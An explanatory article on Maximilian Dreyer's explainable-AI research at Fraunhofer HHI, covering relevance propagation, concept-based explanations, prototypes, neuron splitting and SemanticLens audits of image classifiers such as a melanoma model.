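# Maximilian Dreyer and his explainable AI research at Fraunhofer HHI

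## Career, collaborators and research aims

Maximilian Dreyer is a machine-learning researcher at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin, which works on video, communications technology and artificial intelligence. He works on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. Most of his papers concern image models. Some of these are classifiers that assign a picture to a class such as "horse" or "melanoma". Others belong to the CLIP family, which places images and text in one shared space so that a computer can compare their meanings. His methods show which recognisable patterns a model uses and what its internal parts respond to, and they help engineers correct a model that relies on the wrong features.

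Fraunhofer HHI listed Dreyer in March 2026 as a member of its Explainable Artificial Intelligence group, which Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin head. The latest evidence of his post is *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the end of August 2026 that gives his affiliation as the institute's Department of Artificial Intelligence. The staff list has no biographies, and neither his papers nor the institute's announcements mention his earlier degrees, so his documented career begins with his first publication.

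### The ideas behind the work

A neural network for images passes a picture through many layers of simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the layer before. In Dreyer's papers, a component is any part of the network that a researcher can study on its own, such as a single neuron or a channel (a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at every position in the picture). A concept is a pattern, such as fur or a watermark, that a person can recognise and a component responds to. One component may respond to several unrelated concepts.

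An attribution map is an image that shows how much each pixel contributed to a model's output. Its main practical use is to catch models that give the right answer for a bad reason. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* recounts the best-known case, a classifier that recognised horse pictures by a copyright watermark. The watermark was a spurious feature, meaning that it was correlated with the right answer in the training data but had no real bearing on it. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, about one-fifth of the horse pictures had the mark. When researchers removed the watermark, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

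An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this, because test pictures from the same collection carry the same watermark. The map made the researchers suspicious, and they confirmed their suspicion when the two edits to the picture changed the answer. In much of his later work, Dreyer follows the same two steps but looks for the suspect feature inside the network as well as in the pixels.

The method behind the map was Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which researchers at HHI and the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) introduced in 2015. Both of Dreyer's group heads were among its inventors: the original paper in Fraunhofer HHI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the group's publication list, has Samek as last author and Lapuschkin, under his earlier surname Bach, as first. LRP starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches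 the pixels. At each step it divides the score of a unit among the units that produced it. If z_ij is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j, then unit i receives the share z_ij / Σ_i z_ij of unit j's relevance, where the sum runs over all units that feed into j. A unit that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each of them:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) × R_j

The denominator uses the index k only to distinguish the units being summed over from the particular unit i. The shares for each unit j add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

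An invented network takes two pixels, A and B, as input and has two channels, one for "fur" and one for "eye". Its output for "dog" is 8, of which the fur channel contributed 6 and the eye channel 2. Pixels A and B contributed to the fur channel in a ratio of 3 to 1, so A receives 4.5 of the 6 and B receives 1.5. They contributed equally to the eye channel, so each receives 1 of the 2.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Total |
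|---|---|---|---|
| Through "fur" | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Through "eye" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution map | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 |

The attribution map contains only the bottom row, so it shows that pixel A mattered more than pixel B, but not that pixel A mattered mostly as fur. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the extension of LRP that Dreyer helped develop, keeps the upper rows separate.

In real networks, unlike in the example, contributions can be negative. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator comes close to zero and the shares become very large, so common versions of LRP add a small term to prevent this. The shares also depend on the rule used to divide the relevance. Deleting a pixel with relevance 5.5 will not necessarily lower the output by 5.5, which is one reason the edits in the horse case were worth making. LRP takes little compute because it needs only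 one pass backwards through the network, and Fraunhofer HHI describes it as usable even on language models with billions of parameters.

### Publications and collaborators

The computer-science bibliography CSAuthors lists 18 entries on its page for Maximilian Dreyer, dated 2020 to 2025. Two are preprints of papers also listed in final form. The earliest entry is a book chapter on explainability-driven quantization, written with Daniel Becking and others. CSAuthors lists it under 2020, the year of the workshop behind the book, although the book came out in 2022. Quantization means storing each of a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with only a few bits. This saves memory and computing time but can damage the model if it coarsens an important weight. A weight's size is an imperfect guide to its importance, so the chapter's method uses explanation scores to steer quantization.

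Compression is one of Samek's main research areas, and Dreyer has addressed it in two papers. A 2024 workshop paper covers pruning, the removal of parts of a network, in image models and transformers. A preprint of June 2025 applies pruning to large language models and combines it with the search for circuits, which are subsets of components and connections that together carry out one function. The two tasks fit together well because engineers can use a ranking of components by relevance to choose which ones to delete, and those that remain are candidates for the circuit.

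His work on concepts began in 2022 with the preprint of CRP, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in September 2023. Reduan Achtibat, from the same group, is the first author and Dreyer is the second. A May 2024 copy of Dreyer's GitHub page has the files and scripts for the paper's human study, which suggests that he worked directly on the study.

Achtibat and Dreyer also co-wrote AttnLRP, a 2024 conference paper that adapts LRP to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models and many CLIP models. Without some such extension, LRP, which dates from 2015, would have been of limited use on the models that people now most want to explain. In an ordinary layer, a unit's contribution z_ij is its activity multiplied by a weight fixed in training. An attention layer computes its weights afresh for every input, so its output is a product of two quantities that both depend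 on the input, and the original rule does not specify how to divide relevance between them. AttnLRP supplies rules for these layers.

Dreyer's work with Frederik Pahde, another member of the group, is mainly on correcting models. Their papers include *Reveal to Revise* (2023), whose code is also on Dreyer's GitHub page, and *Navigating Neural Space*, which they presented at a conference in April 2025. Pahde is the first author of the latter and Dreyer the second. *Navigating Neural Space* is about concept activation vectors (CAVs), which are directions in a model's internal activity that represent a concept. Engineers need to know which direction represents a watermark before they can suppress it inside a model.

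Both men also co-wrote, with eight others, the August 2026 paper on ICON, a project led by Roshan Prakash Rane of the University of Tübingen that casts some doubt on how researchers use CAVs. Rane and colleagues argue that the usual tests measure whether a concept is detectable in a layer's activity, when the important question is whether the model relies on it. They trained ten versions of a skin-cancer classifier, adding the outline of a microscope lens to between 0 and 90 per cent of the melanoma pictures. They then tested the version trained without the lens on sets of pictures in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. A linear probe (a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept from a layer's activity) wrongly gave the lens up to 12 per cent of the total importance, and two kinds of CAV also wrongly scored it high. ICON, which divides the variation in a layer's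 activity among all the concepts at once, gave the lens less than 1 per cent in the last two layers.

The result comes from an artifact that the researchers inserted themselves, so the right answer is known. It matters more for auditing than for correction, because a CAV can point in a useful direction even if its score poorly measures how much the model relies on the concept. Still, the result is a reason for caution about a tool that part of Pahde and Dreyer's own work depends on.

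Samek and Lapuschkin appear on most of Dreyer's papers, and both help direct the research. Samek heads the AI department at HHI and is a professor at TU Berlin (BIFOLD, *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*). When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article on SemanticLens, a method for describing and searching a model's components, Fraunhofer HHI (2025) credited it to a team under Lapuschkin and Samek, although Dreyer is the first author. In this field the first author has usually done the largest share of the work and the last authors have usually directed it, so this credit is consistent with Dreyer's first authorship. The positions in these papers therefore belong to the group as much as to Dreyer.

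### The dissertation and its aims

There is no known talk or interview by Dreyer on AI safety. News items on his joint projects quote his group heads instead, with Lapuschkin discussing CRP for BIFOLD and Samek discussing SemanticLens in the HHI article on horses and airplanes. Dreyer's views are therefore known from his papers and his single-author doctoral dissertation, which is in TU Berlin's repository.

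Dreyer's dissertation starts from the problem that people have limited understanding and control of AI models, which now have up to trillions of parameters and learn from billions of examples. This hinders safe use in critical domains such as medical diagnosis, where safety means that a model behaves dependably and that someone can check that it does. Dreyer also points to regulation such as the EU AI Act, which calls for transparency.

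Dreyer argues that existing methods each explain only one aspect of a model and that most require a person to inspect explanations one at a time. Two of his four requirements for better explanations are that they be mechanistic and comprehensive. By mechanistic, he means that they extend to a model's individual components. Comprehensive explanations combine several views of the same component: how much it contributed to an output, where in the image it responded, and what kind of pattern it generally responds to. A user study tests this combination.

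The third requirement is that explanations be scalable, because the first two increase the amount of material to examine and a network may have many thousands of components. The dissertation proposes summarising this material, for instance by describing a model's behaviour over a whole dataset with a small set of typical cases, or by giving each component a position in a space of meanings so that a user can search for it by typing a word. Summaries tend to hide rare cases, which are often where a model fails, so Dreyer wants the same methods to flag outliers and deviations automatically. He also proposes measures of how interpretable a component is to people, which are checked in a further user study, since summarising components that nobody understands would be of little help.

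The last requirement is that explanations be actionable, meaning they lead directly to ways of improving the model. The dissertation includes correction techniques for this, and its experiments use vision models. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues pursue the same aim from the user's side. They observe that a component with a high attribution score may accompany a prediction without driving it, and that practitioners mostly lack tools to test this. They therefore let users turn components up or down and see the effect, much as the researchers in the horse case did with the watermark.

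Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) open *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* with a broader argument for working at the level of components. They compare AI models with aeroplanes, which engineers can verify because they understand what each part does and how it depends on the others. The inner workings of AI models are largely opaque, so nobody can verify them in this way, and trust suffers. They conclude that a method that describes every component without human labour would narrow the gap. In its announcement, Fraunhofer HHI added that an Airbus A340-600 has more than four million parts, and that engineers must understand and document what each one does.

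The comparison is persuasive about scale. No one person can know four million parts, but aviation manages because the knowledge is recorded part by part and others can check it. The comparison is weaker on what to check against. Inspectors compare an aircraft part with a specification written before it was built, but a network's components have no specification because, as Labarta and colleagues themselves note, they take shape through optimisation over billions of parameters rather than deliberate design. A complete catalogue of what each component responds to would therefore mostly record what the network contains, rather than show whether each component is as it should be.

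Dreyer and his co-authors partly address this by using an outside standard. For melanoma, doctors already have the ABCDE rule, which directs attention to a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution over time. Dreyer and his colleagues check whether a classifier's components correspond to these criteria or to something else, such as a spurious feature. This works where a profession has written down what counts as a good reason, but no one has yet done so for many of the things people ask of AI models.

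## Explaining predictions through concepts

An attribution map shows where a model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use bird species to illustrate this problem. The attribution maps nearly always mark the head or upper body, whichever species the model recognised, so a viewer cannot tell whether the eye's colour, the eye's shape or the beak mattered. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) splits such a map into one map per concept. The paper lists Achtibat and Dreyer as equal contributors.

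### Following one concept at a time

On its way back to the pixels, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) works out a relevance score for every unit inside the network. Before CRP, researchers mostly ignored these intermediate scores. CRP lets the user pick one or more channels in a layer and sets the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero. The backward pass then continues as usual. Unit j sends unit i, in the layer below, the amount

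R_(i←j)(x | θ) = ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) × m_j × R_j(x | θ)

Here x is the picture and θ is the set of chosen components. The factor m_j is 1 if unit j belongs to a chosen component and 0 otherwise. In layers where the user has chosen nothing, m_j is 1 everywhere and the formula is the same as in LRP. Choosing two channels in the same layer keeps the relevance that passes through either of them, while choosing channels in two different layers keeps only the relevance that passes through both.

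In the invented "dog" network of the previous section, choosing only "fur" gives pixel A 4.5 and pixel B 1.5, and choosing only "eye" gives each pixel 1. Each map adds up to that concept's contribution to the output, 6 for fur and 2 for the eye, so fur accounts for three-quarters of the output.

Ordinary maps can make a small feature look more important than it is, and these totals correct that impression. In the paper's dog picture, fur contributes more than the eye, but its relevance spreads over much of the body while the eye's falls on a few pixels. Suppose the 6 units for fur cover 600 pixels and the 2 units for the eye cover 20. Each fur pixel gets 0.01 and each eye pixel 0.1, so the eye looks ten times as bright although it contributes a third as much.

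A user can also add up a concept's relevance over one region of the picture, or trace the concept to simpler ones in the layer below. For a picture of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel for "animal on branch" to lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

The number of channels to inspect is large but not unmanageable. VGG-16, an older image classifier, has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. Across 250 pictures, an average of 100 of these channels carried 95 per cent of the relevance in favour of the prediction. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels cut the output by 95 per cent. This is good evidence that the ranking finds channels the model depends on, but it doesn't show what those channels respond to.

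### Choosing pictures to illustrate a channel

Researchers usually illustrate a channel with the pictures that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization, which selects the pictures in which the channel contributed most to the output. They then crop each picture and black out the parts irrelevant to the channel.

They prefer Relevance Maximization because a channel can be very active without affecting the answer. For example, a unit might receive a from one channel and b from another, and output a − b, or zero if the result is negative. In one picture a is 5 and b is 6, so the unit outputs zero and no relevance flows back to the first channel. In another picture a is 3 and b is 1, so the unit outputs 2 and the first channel receives some relevance. The usual method would illustrate the first channel with the first picture, where a is larger, and Relevance Maximization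 would use the second.

One VGG-16 channel responded most strongly to brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but it was most relevant to the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. This suggests that the model uses the channel partly to recognise reptile scales. The channel was most relevant in a picture of an alligator, where it ranked second in its layer and carried 5.1 per cent of the total relevance. It ranked 27th, with 0.8 per cent, in the picture that activated it most, which showed an ambulance.

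The researchers still recommend looking at both sets, since each shows a different side of the channel. Looking at both also helps because Relevance Maximization relies on the same LRP scores as the maps, so if LRP divides the relevance badly, the maps and its example pictures will mislead in the same direction. Rane and colleagues make the same general point about concept activation vectors in their 2026 paper on ICON.

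### The human study

To test whether concept-based explanations help people, Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16, adding a thick black border to some or all of the training pictures. For the first version, only pictures from 30 classes had the border, so the model could use it as a shortcut. For the second, every picture had it, so it didn't help the model tell classes apart. Cropping the border out of the test pictures lowered the first model's output by 31.2 per cent on average and the second's by 0.3 per cent. The researchers therefore knew, for each picture, whether the border mattered to the model's prediction.

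They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, half from each model, and had to decide whether the border had influenced the prediction. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. Besides LRP and CRP, the study tested three other methods. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel as a blank image turns into the real one. SHAP hides parts of the picture in many combinations, and Grad-CAM draws a coarse map from a late layer.

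| Method | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Clarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9 | 76.1 | 64.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7 | 70.5 | 64.9 |
| SHAP | 58.3 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| LRP | 56.6 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7 | 77.0 | 70.7 |

Participants rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanations, but these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. The group that saw Integrated Gradients was the most confident but did no better than chance, while the group that saw CRP did best but found its explanations the least clear, perhaps because there was more to take in. The CRP group recognised the border's influence 89 per cent of the time but correctly ruled it out only 73 per cent.

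The 17-point lead over Grad-CAM is large for groups of this size. However, besides separate maps, the CRP group saw example pictures for the four most relevant concepts, each with a suggested text label. A captioning program had written the labels, and the researchers had corrected them where they thought it necessary. Any label that mentioned the border would have given away much of the answer. The study therefore supports the combination of maps, examples and labels, but cannot show how much of the gain came from the labels. The participants also knew which flaw to look for, whereas an engineer checking a new model usually does not.

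### Segmentation and object detection

Many practical systems also have to locate objects. A segmentation model assigns every pixel to a class, and a detection model draws a box around each object. An ordinary attribution map is of little use for these models because it tends to resemble the model's own output. The map for a bus, for example, is roughly the shape of the bus. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) extended CRP to such models under the name L-CRP.

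Only the starting point of the backward pass changes. For segmentation, L-CRP gives a relevance of 1 to every output pixel the model assigned to the class and 0 to the rest. For detection, it starts from the class score of a single box, so two dogs in one picture get separate explanations. The researchers tested this on four models, including the widely used detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6.

They first checked whether relevance identifies the important channels better than activation does, by switching off the highest-ranked channels in turn and measuring how far the output fell. On YOLOv6, the best version of LRP scored 1.45 and the best activation measure 1.00, where higher is better. Relevance also scored higher on the other three models. The plain gradient, a simpler measure of how sensitive the output is to each channel, scored higher than LRP on one of the segmentation models, so the results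 support relevance in general more than LRP in particular.

To find reliance on the background, Dreyer and colleagues gave each concept a context score:

C = positive relevance outside the object ÷ all positive relevance

The score is an average over the pictures in which the concept was most relevant. A score of 0 means the model uses the concept only on the object itself, and a score of 1 means only on the surroundings. The score must be calculated separately for each class, because one channel may respond both to waves around a boat and to the folds of a blanket on a bed.

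The researchers then replaced backgrounds with noise or plain colours and recorded how much each concept's relevance changed. If the context scores are right, the relevance of high-scoring concepts should change most. The correlation between the scores and the measured changes ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 across the four models. The typical gap between them was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 for scores based on activation. Activation-based scores overestimate the role of the background because a channel for giraffe skin, for example, responds to every giraffe in the picture, not just the one in the box.

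In one test, the scores showed that YOLOv6 used dog concepts to detect frisbees. When the researchers painted the dog out of a picture, the model missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog concepts inside the network lowered the frisbee score by about 6 per cent in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. That modest drop is a better guide to the usual size of the effect than the missed frisbee.

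A second test compared surfboards with people. In the training data, 97 per cent of pictures with a surfboard also had a person, but only 5 per cent of pictures with a person had a surfboard. Using people to find surfboards can therefore help a model more than the reverse, and the researchers found that the model did rely more on people to find surfboards. In some pictures, switching off three background concepts was enough to make the model miss the surfboard.

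Whether this reliance on context is a fault depends on the task. A person standing on the water is fair evidence for a surfboard, and people use such evidence too, but relying on it becomes a problem if the model has to find boards that have drifted away from their riders. The context score measures the reliance, and someone who knows the application has to judge whether it is a fault. Practitioners can run the switching-off test themselves with the controls that Labarta and colleagues proposed in 2026.

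### An application to brain scans

Dreyer also co-authored a 2024 study, led by Christian Tinauer, that applied CRP to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The researchers trained a network to distinguish 117 patients with Alzheimer's disease from 219 healthy controls, using scans that reflect the amount of iron in brain tissue. The most relevant concepts lay mainly in and around the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. This agreed with earlier tissue studies and with a conventional comparison of brain regions.

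The agreement makes it less likely that the network relied on something irrelevant, such as the edge of the scan. But the network could still have responded to signs of age rather than disease, because iron builds up in the basal ganglia with both, and location alone cannot distinguish them. The agreement also does not show that the network would help a doctor diagnose a new patient, which would require a trial on people whose diagnosis was still uncertain.

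### Comparing a prediction with typical ones

CRP explains one picture at a time, so the user has to decide whether the mixture of concepts is normal. For example, a flamingo prediction that relies on feathers, red colour and water might be typical or a warning sign. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) address this in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method that compares each prediction with the model's usual behaviour for that class.

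PCX starts with the training pictures of one class. For each picture, it records the relevance of every channel in a chosen layer as a list of numbers, ν, scaled so that the absolute values add up to one. Pictures that the model recognises in similar ways have similar lists and form clusters.

PCX then describes the clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

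p(ν) = Σ_i λ_i × N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i)

Each distribution N has a centre μ_i and a covariance matrix Σ_i, which describes how much each concept varies and which concepts vary together. The weights λ_i add up to one. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way the model recognises the class. Since a centre is an average and not a real picture, PCX displays the training picture closest to it.

For a new picture, PCX computes the log-likelihood, log p(ν). A low value means the model reached its answer in an unusual way. The difference ν − μ_i shows which concepts are responsible. If the flamingo prototype has relevances of 0.3 for red and 0.1 for water, and a new picture has 0.1 and 0.3, the differences are −0.2 and +0.2, so the model used less red and more water than usual. In the paper's example, a rather pale flamingo surrounded by a lot of water produced this pattern.

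Dreyer and colleagues tested whether relevance forms cleaner clusters than activation. They pooled pictures of eight related animal classes, such as various kinds of cat, fitted eight prototypes and counted how often new pictures were assigned to the right one. Depending on the network, this happened 56 to 71 per cent of the time with LRP relevances and 25 to 42 per cent with activations.

They also tested whether PCX can recognise pictures unlike the model's training data, such as a room shown to a model trained only on birds. The table gives the average area under the curve (AUC), the percentage chance that a method ranks a random unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50. Of the rival methods, maximum softmax flags pictures that the model classifies with low confidence, Energy combines the model's raw scores for all classes, and Mahalanobis measures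 how far a picture's activations are from the typical ones.

| Training data | PCX | Energy | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 98.0 | 87.4 | 92.0 | 80.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 87.2 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet (50 of 1,000 classes) | 99.1 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 84.3 |

PCX performed best on birds and was a close second on the other two datasets. Much of its lead over Energy on birds came from one network, EfficientNet, on which Energy performed badly. On the other two networks, the lead was about 3 points. The researchers used a single prototype per class in these tests, so the results support using relevance lists but provide little evidence about the benefit of several prototypes.

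Unlike the other detectors, PCX explains each verdict. It wrongly accepted one blurry foreign picture as a "Windsor tie", and comparing the picture with the prototype showed that the model had relied on a concept for blur in both. Many of the training pictures of ties had low resolution, and the model had learned to treat blur as a sign of a tie.

For the class "carton", the prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole picture. Because the watermark is part of the model's normal behaviour for cartons, the likelihood does not mark a picture that has it as unusual, and someone has to look at the prototype to notice the fault.

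The researchers also found a group of training pictures that lay far from the prototype and showed cats sitting in cartons. The model used the cats as evidence for "carton" and was highly confident, so checking its confidence would have missed these pictures. When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, the cat pictures got their own, so such pictures would then count as typical too. Which pictures PCX flags therefore depends on how many prototypes the user chooses. More prototypes describe the class in finer detail, but they also change more when the training pictures change, and their covariances become unreliable when there are few pictures to estimate them from.

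### One channel, one concept

All three papers treat each channel as one concept. This is convenient because the channels already exist and nobody has to search for better units, but the papers also contain evidence that a channel can represent more than one concept. The VGG-16 channel for cars and reptile scales has at least two meanings, and a CRP map shows where the channel mattered but not which meaning was involved. Restricting the example pictures to one class helps, since the channel probably has one meaning for alligators and another for limousines, but the channel itself still has multiple meanings.

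A concept can also be spread over several channels. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that all responded to buttons and keys. Relevance showed that the model used these seemingly redundant channels to tell similar objects apart. Channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard keys did the opposite. Merging them into one "button" concept would have hidden this difference.

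The assumption weakens the explanations more than the measurements. Switching off a channel has the same effect whatever people call it, and PCX can compute a likelihood from channels that nobody understands. The formulas also work with directions that combine several channels, and Dreyer and colleagues say they chose single channels for simplicity. They leave open which directions would be easiest for people to interpret.

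Whatever the unit, a person has to look at the example pictures and decide what they have in common, which is often hard. For a picture of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels pointed to the animal's face, and Achtibat and colleagues could not say with confidence what any of those four detected. Channels in a network trained only on birds were even harder to interpret, because every example picture showed a bird.

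People can also be confident but wrong about what a channel detects. In one set of uncropped examples, a bright red dot on a bird's head stood out, but the channel was responding to the stripes on its breast. The researchers admit in a footnote that they were misled themselves. In the PCX paper, one of the channels relevant to cartons appears to detect spider webs, or thin lines in general, and the researchers think the writing on boxes or the watermark activates it. An engineer who took the label "spider web" literally would search the carton pictures for webs and overlook the watermark.

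## Finding out what components encode

No single label can describe a channel that detects both cars and reptile scales. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) proposed splitting such polysemantic components into parts with one meaning each. They assume that a component has several meanings because a separate circuit runs through it for each one. For example, a neuron may give the same output for a dog as for a maze, but different units in the layer below produce that output in each case.

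### Splitting a neuron

PURE starts with the 100 pictures that activate neuron k most. For each picture, it estimates how much every unit i in the layer below contributed:

R_i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i

A_i and A_k are the activities of unit i and neuron k, and the derivative measures how strongly neuron k responds to a small change in unit i. PURE then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the pictures by their lists of contributions. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" neuron, and PURE assigns a new picture to the cluster with the nearest centre.

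Suppose a neuron outputs 2a + 3b, where a measures shaggy fur and b measures parallel lines. A picture of a dog with a = 6 and b = 0 gives contributions of 12 and 0, and a picture of a maze with a = 0 and b = 4 gives 0 and 12. The neuron outputs 12 for both pictures, but we can tell them apart by their contributions.

The researchers tested PURE on three sizes of ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output showed clear signs of encoding several concepts. One responded to lipstick and wild boar, another to printed letters and orcas, and a third to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

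An earlier method clusters the pictures by the activity of the whole layer. To compare it with PURE, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each picture to the part that mattered to the neuron and measured the distances between the crops in CLIP's space. PURE separated the clusters better on all three networks, with any number of clusters from two to five. It did almost as well as DINOv2, a large vision model that compared the crops directly. Layer activity does worse because it reflects everything in the picture. For example, a boat or aeroplane changes the layer's activity but is irrelevant to a neuron that detects vegetation on the horizon.

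The user has to choose the number of clusters, and two are too few for a neuron with three meanings. CLIP is also an imperfect measure. One neuron appeared to detect triangular shapes in both dogs' ears and toy windmills. CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, although the model apparently treated them as the same thing. The researchers leave open whether the aim should be to separate what looks different to people or what is different to the model.

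In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism, arguing that circuit research on vision models has identified which components matter but not how information travels between them. PURE is open to this criticism because its experiments go only one layer down. Żukowska and colleagues instead test a vision transformer's connections one by one and keep those that the classification depends on. For language models, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) offers a simpler remedy by giving one feature several descriptions.

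### Describing components with SemanticLens

After PURE splits a neuron, someone still has to name the parts, a step that SemanticLens automates. Dreyer and Jim Berend contributed equally to the SemanticLens paper, which appeared as a preprint in January 2025. Fraunhofer HHI hosts a public demo and gives 14 August 2025 as the date the paper was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

SemanticLens first collects the pictures that activate component k most, usually 30 of them. It uses CRP to crop each one to the part that matters to the component. A CLIP model F then turns each crop x into a list of numbers, and SemanticLens averages these lists:

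ϑ_k = (1/n) × Σ F(x)

Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds that appear in only a few of the crops. The result, ϑ_k, is the component's position in CLIP's space of meanings. When a user searches for a text t, SemanticLens ranks the components by

score = cos(ϑ_k, t) − cos(ϑ_k, t_empty)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The text t might be "an image of a watermark", and t_empty is the same phrase without the concept. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that comes from their shared wording. To label a component, SemanticLens picks the best-scoring text from a list, or none if every score is too low.

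Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 classifier for "person" and found one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The model used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums, which may indicate a fairness problem. They also found neurons for watermarks and bioluminescence, and 146 neurons in the last layer whose best label was "dog". No neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, so the researchers suggest adding training data to fill this gap.

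The same space can be used to compare models. For each component of one model, SemanticLens finds the most similar component of the other and averages these similarities. A less extensively trained ResNet-50 used one mop-like concept for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The better-trained version had a separate concept for the dog.

### Measuring how interpretable a component is

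The positions also yield measures of interpretability. Clarity is the average similarity between all pairs of a component's n example pictures, where v_i is CLIP's list for picture i:

clarity = Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) cos(v_i, v_j) / (n(n − 1))

Clarity is low if the examples have little in common, but it cannot distinguish a component with two clear meanings from one with no clear meaning. For this, SemanticLens splits the examples into two clusters, adds up the lists in each to get V_1 and V_2, and computes

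polysemanticity = 1 − cos(V_1, V_2)

For two pictures of dogs and two of mazes, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, clarity is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 6, or about 0.37. Polysemanticity is about 0.89, which suggests two distinct meanings.

Redundancy applies to a set of m components. It is the average similarity of each one to its closest neighbour in the set:

redundancy = (1/m) × Σ_k max_(j≠k) cos(ϑ_k, ϑ_j)

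Components with similar meanings may still have different functions, as with the channels for buttons and keys, so high redundancy alone is a poor reason to delete them.

To check the measures against human judgement, the researchers recruited more than 218 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In separate studies of similarity, clarity and polysemanticity, the computed values correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74. Participants also picked the odd one out of three concepts, a task on which the computed measures often did better than the participants. The researchers caution that Mechanical Turk participants have a financial reason to hurry. The study supports using the measures to rank components by how they look to people, but it does not test whether the model also distinguishes between two pictures that look different to people, which was the problem with the ears and windmills.

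Among common classifiers, vision transformers scored lower on clarity than ResNets. Small networks tended to be more polysemantic, perhaps because they have too few neurons for all their concepts, while large ones were more redundant. Penalising activity during training, so that fewer neurons are active at once, improved scores on all the measures. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made the components of one network clearer but also more redundant.

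### Auditing a model

In an audit, the user writes two lists, one of valid concepts and one of spurious ones. SemanticLens compares every component with both lists, and CRP shows how much each component contributes to the answer. A person needs to review the components that match neither list.

For the class "ox", the list of valid features included curved horns and a wide muzzle. Some of the relevant neurons in the ResNet instead encoded palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear in training pictures of oxen. The researchers then generated pictures with these features but no ox. When a picture had only one of them, the model almost always gave it a lower "ox" score than a real ox picture (AUC above 98 per cent). When all three were present, the AUC fell to 91 per cent, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The researchers audited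 26 other classes and found relevant spurious or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel".

The audit of a melanoma classifier applies the same procedure where mistakes are more serious. The model was a VGG-16 trained to separate melanoma from other skin lesions, using a public collection of 25,331 pictures. A CLIP model trained on skin lesions took the place of the general one. For the valid list, Dreyer and colleagues translated the dermatologists' ABCDE rule into visible patterns:

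| Criterion | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | asymmetric lesion |
| Border | ragged border |
| Colour | blue-white veil |
| Diameter | large lesion |
| Evolving | crusty surface |

The last is a rough substitute, since a single image cannot show change over time. The list of spurious features contained hairs, plasters, reddish skin, rulers, skin markings and dark image corners.

The classifier had components for valid signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks for melanoma and a regular border for harmless lesions. But neuron 272 encoded red skin, neuron 508 blue plasters and neuron 403 a measuring scale. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "other", so a plaster could push the model towards missing a cancer. The scale counted slightly more towards melanoma.

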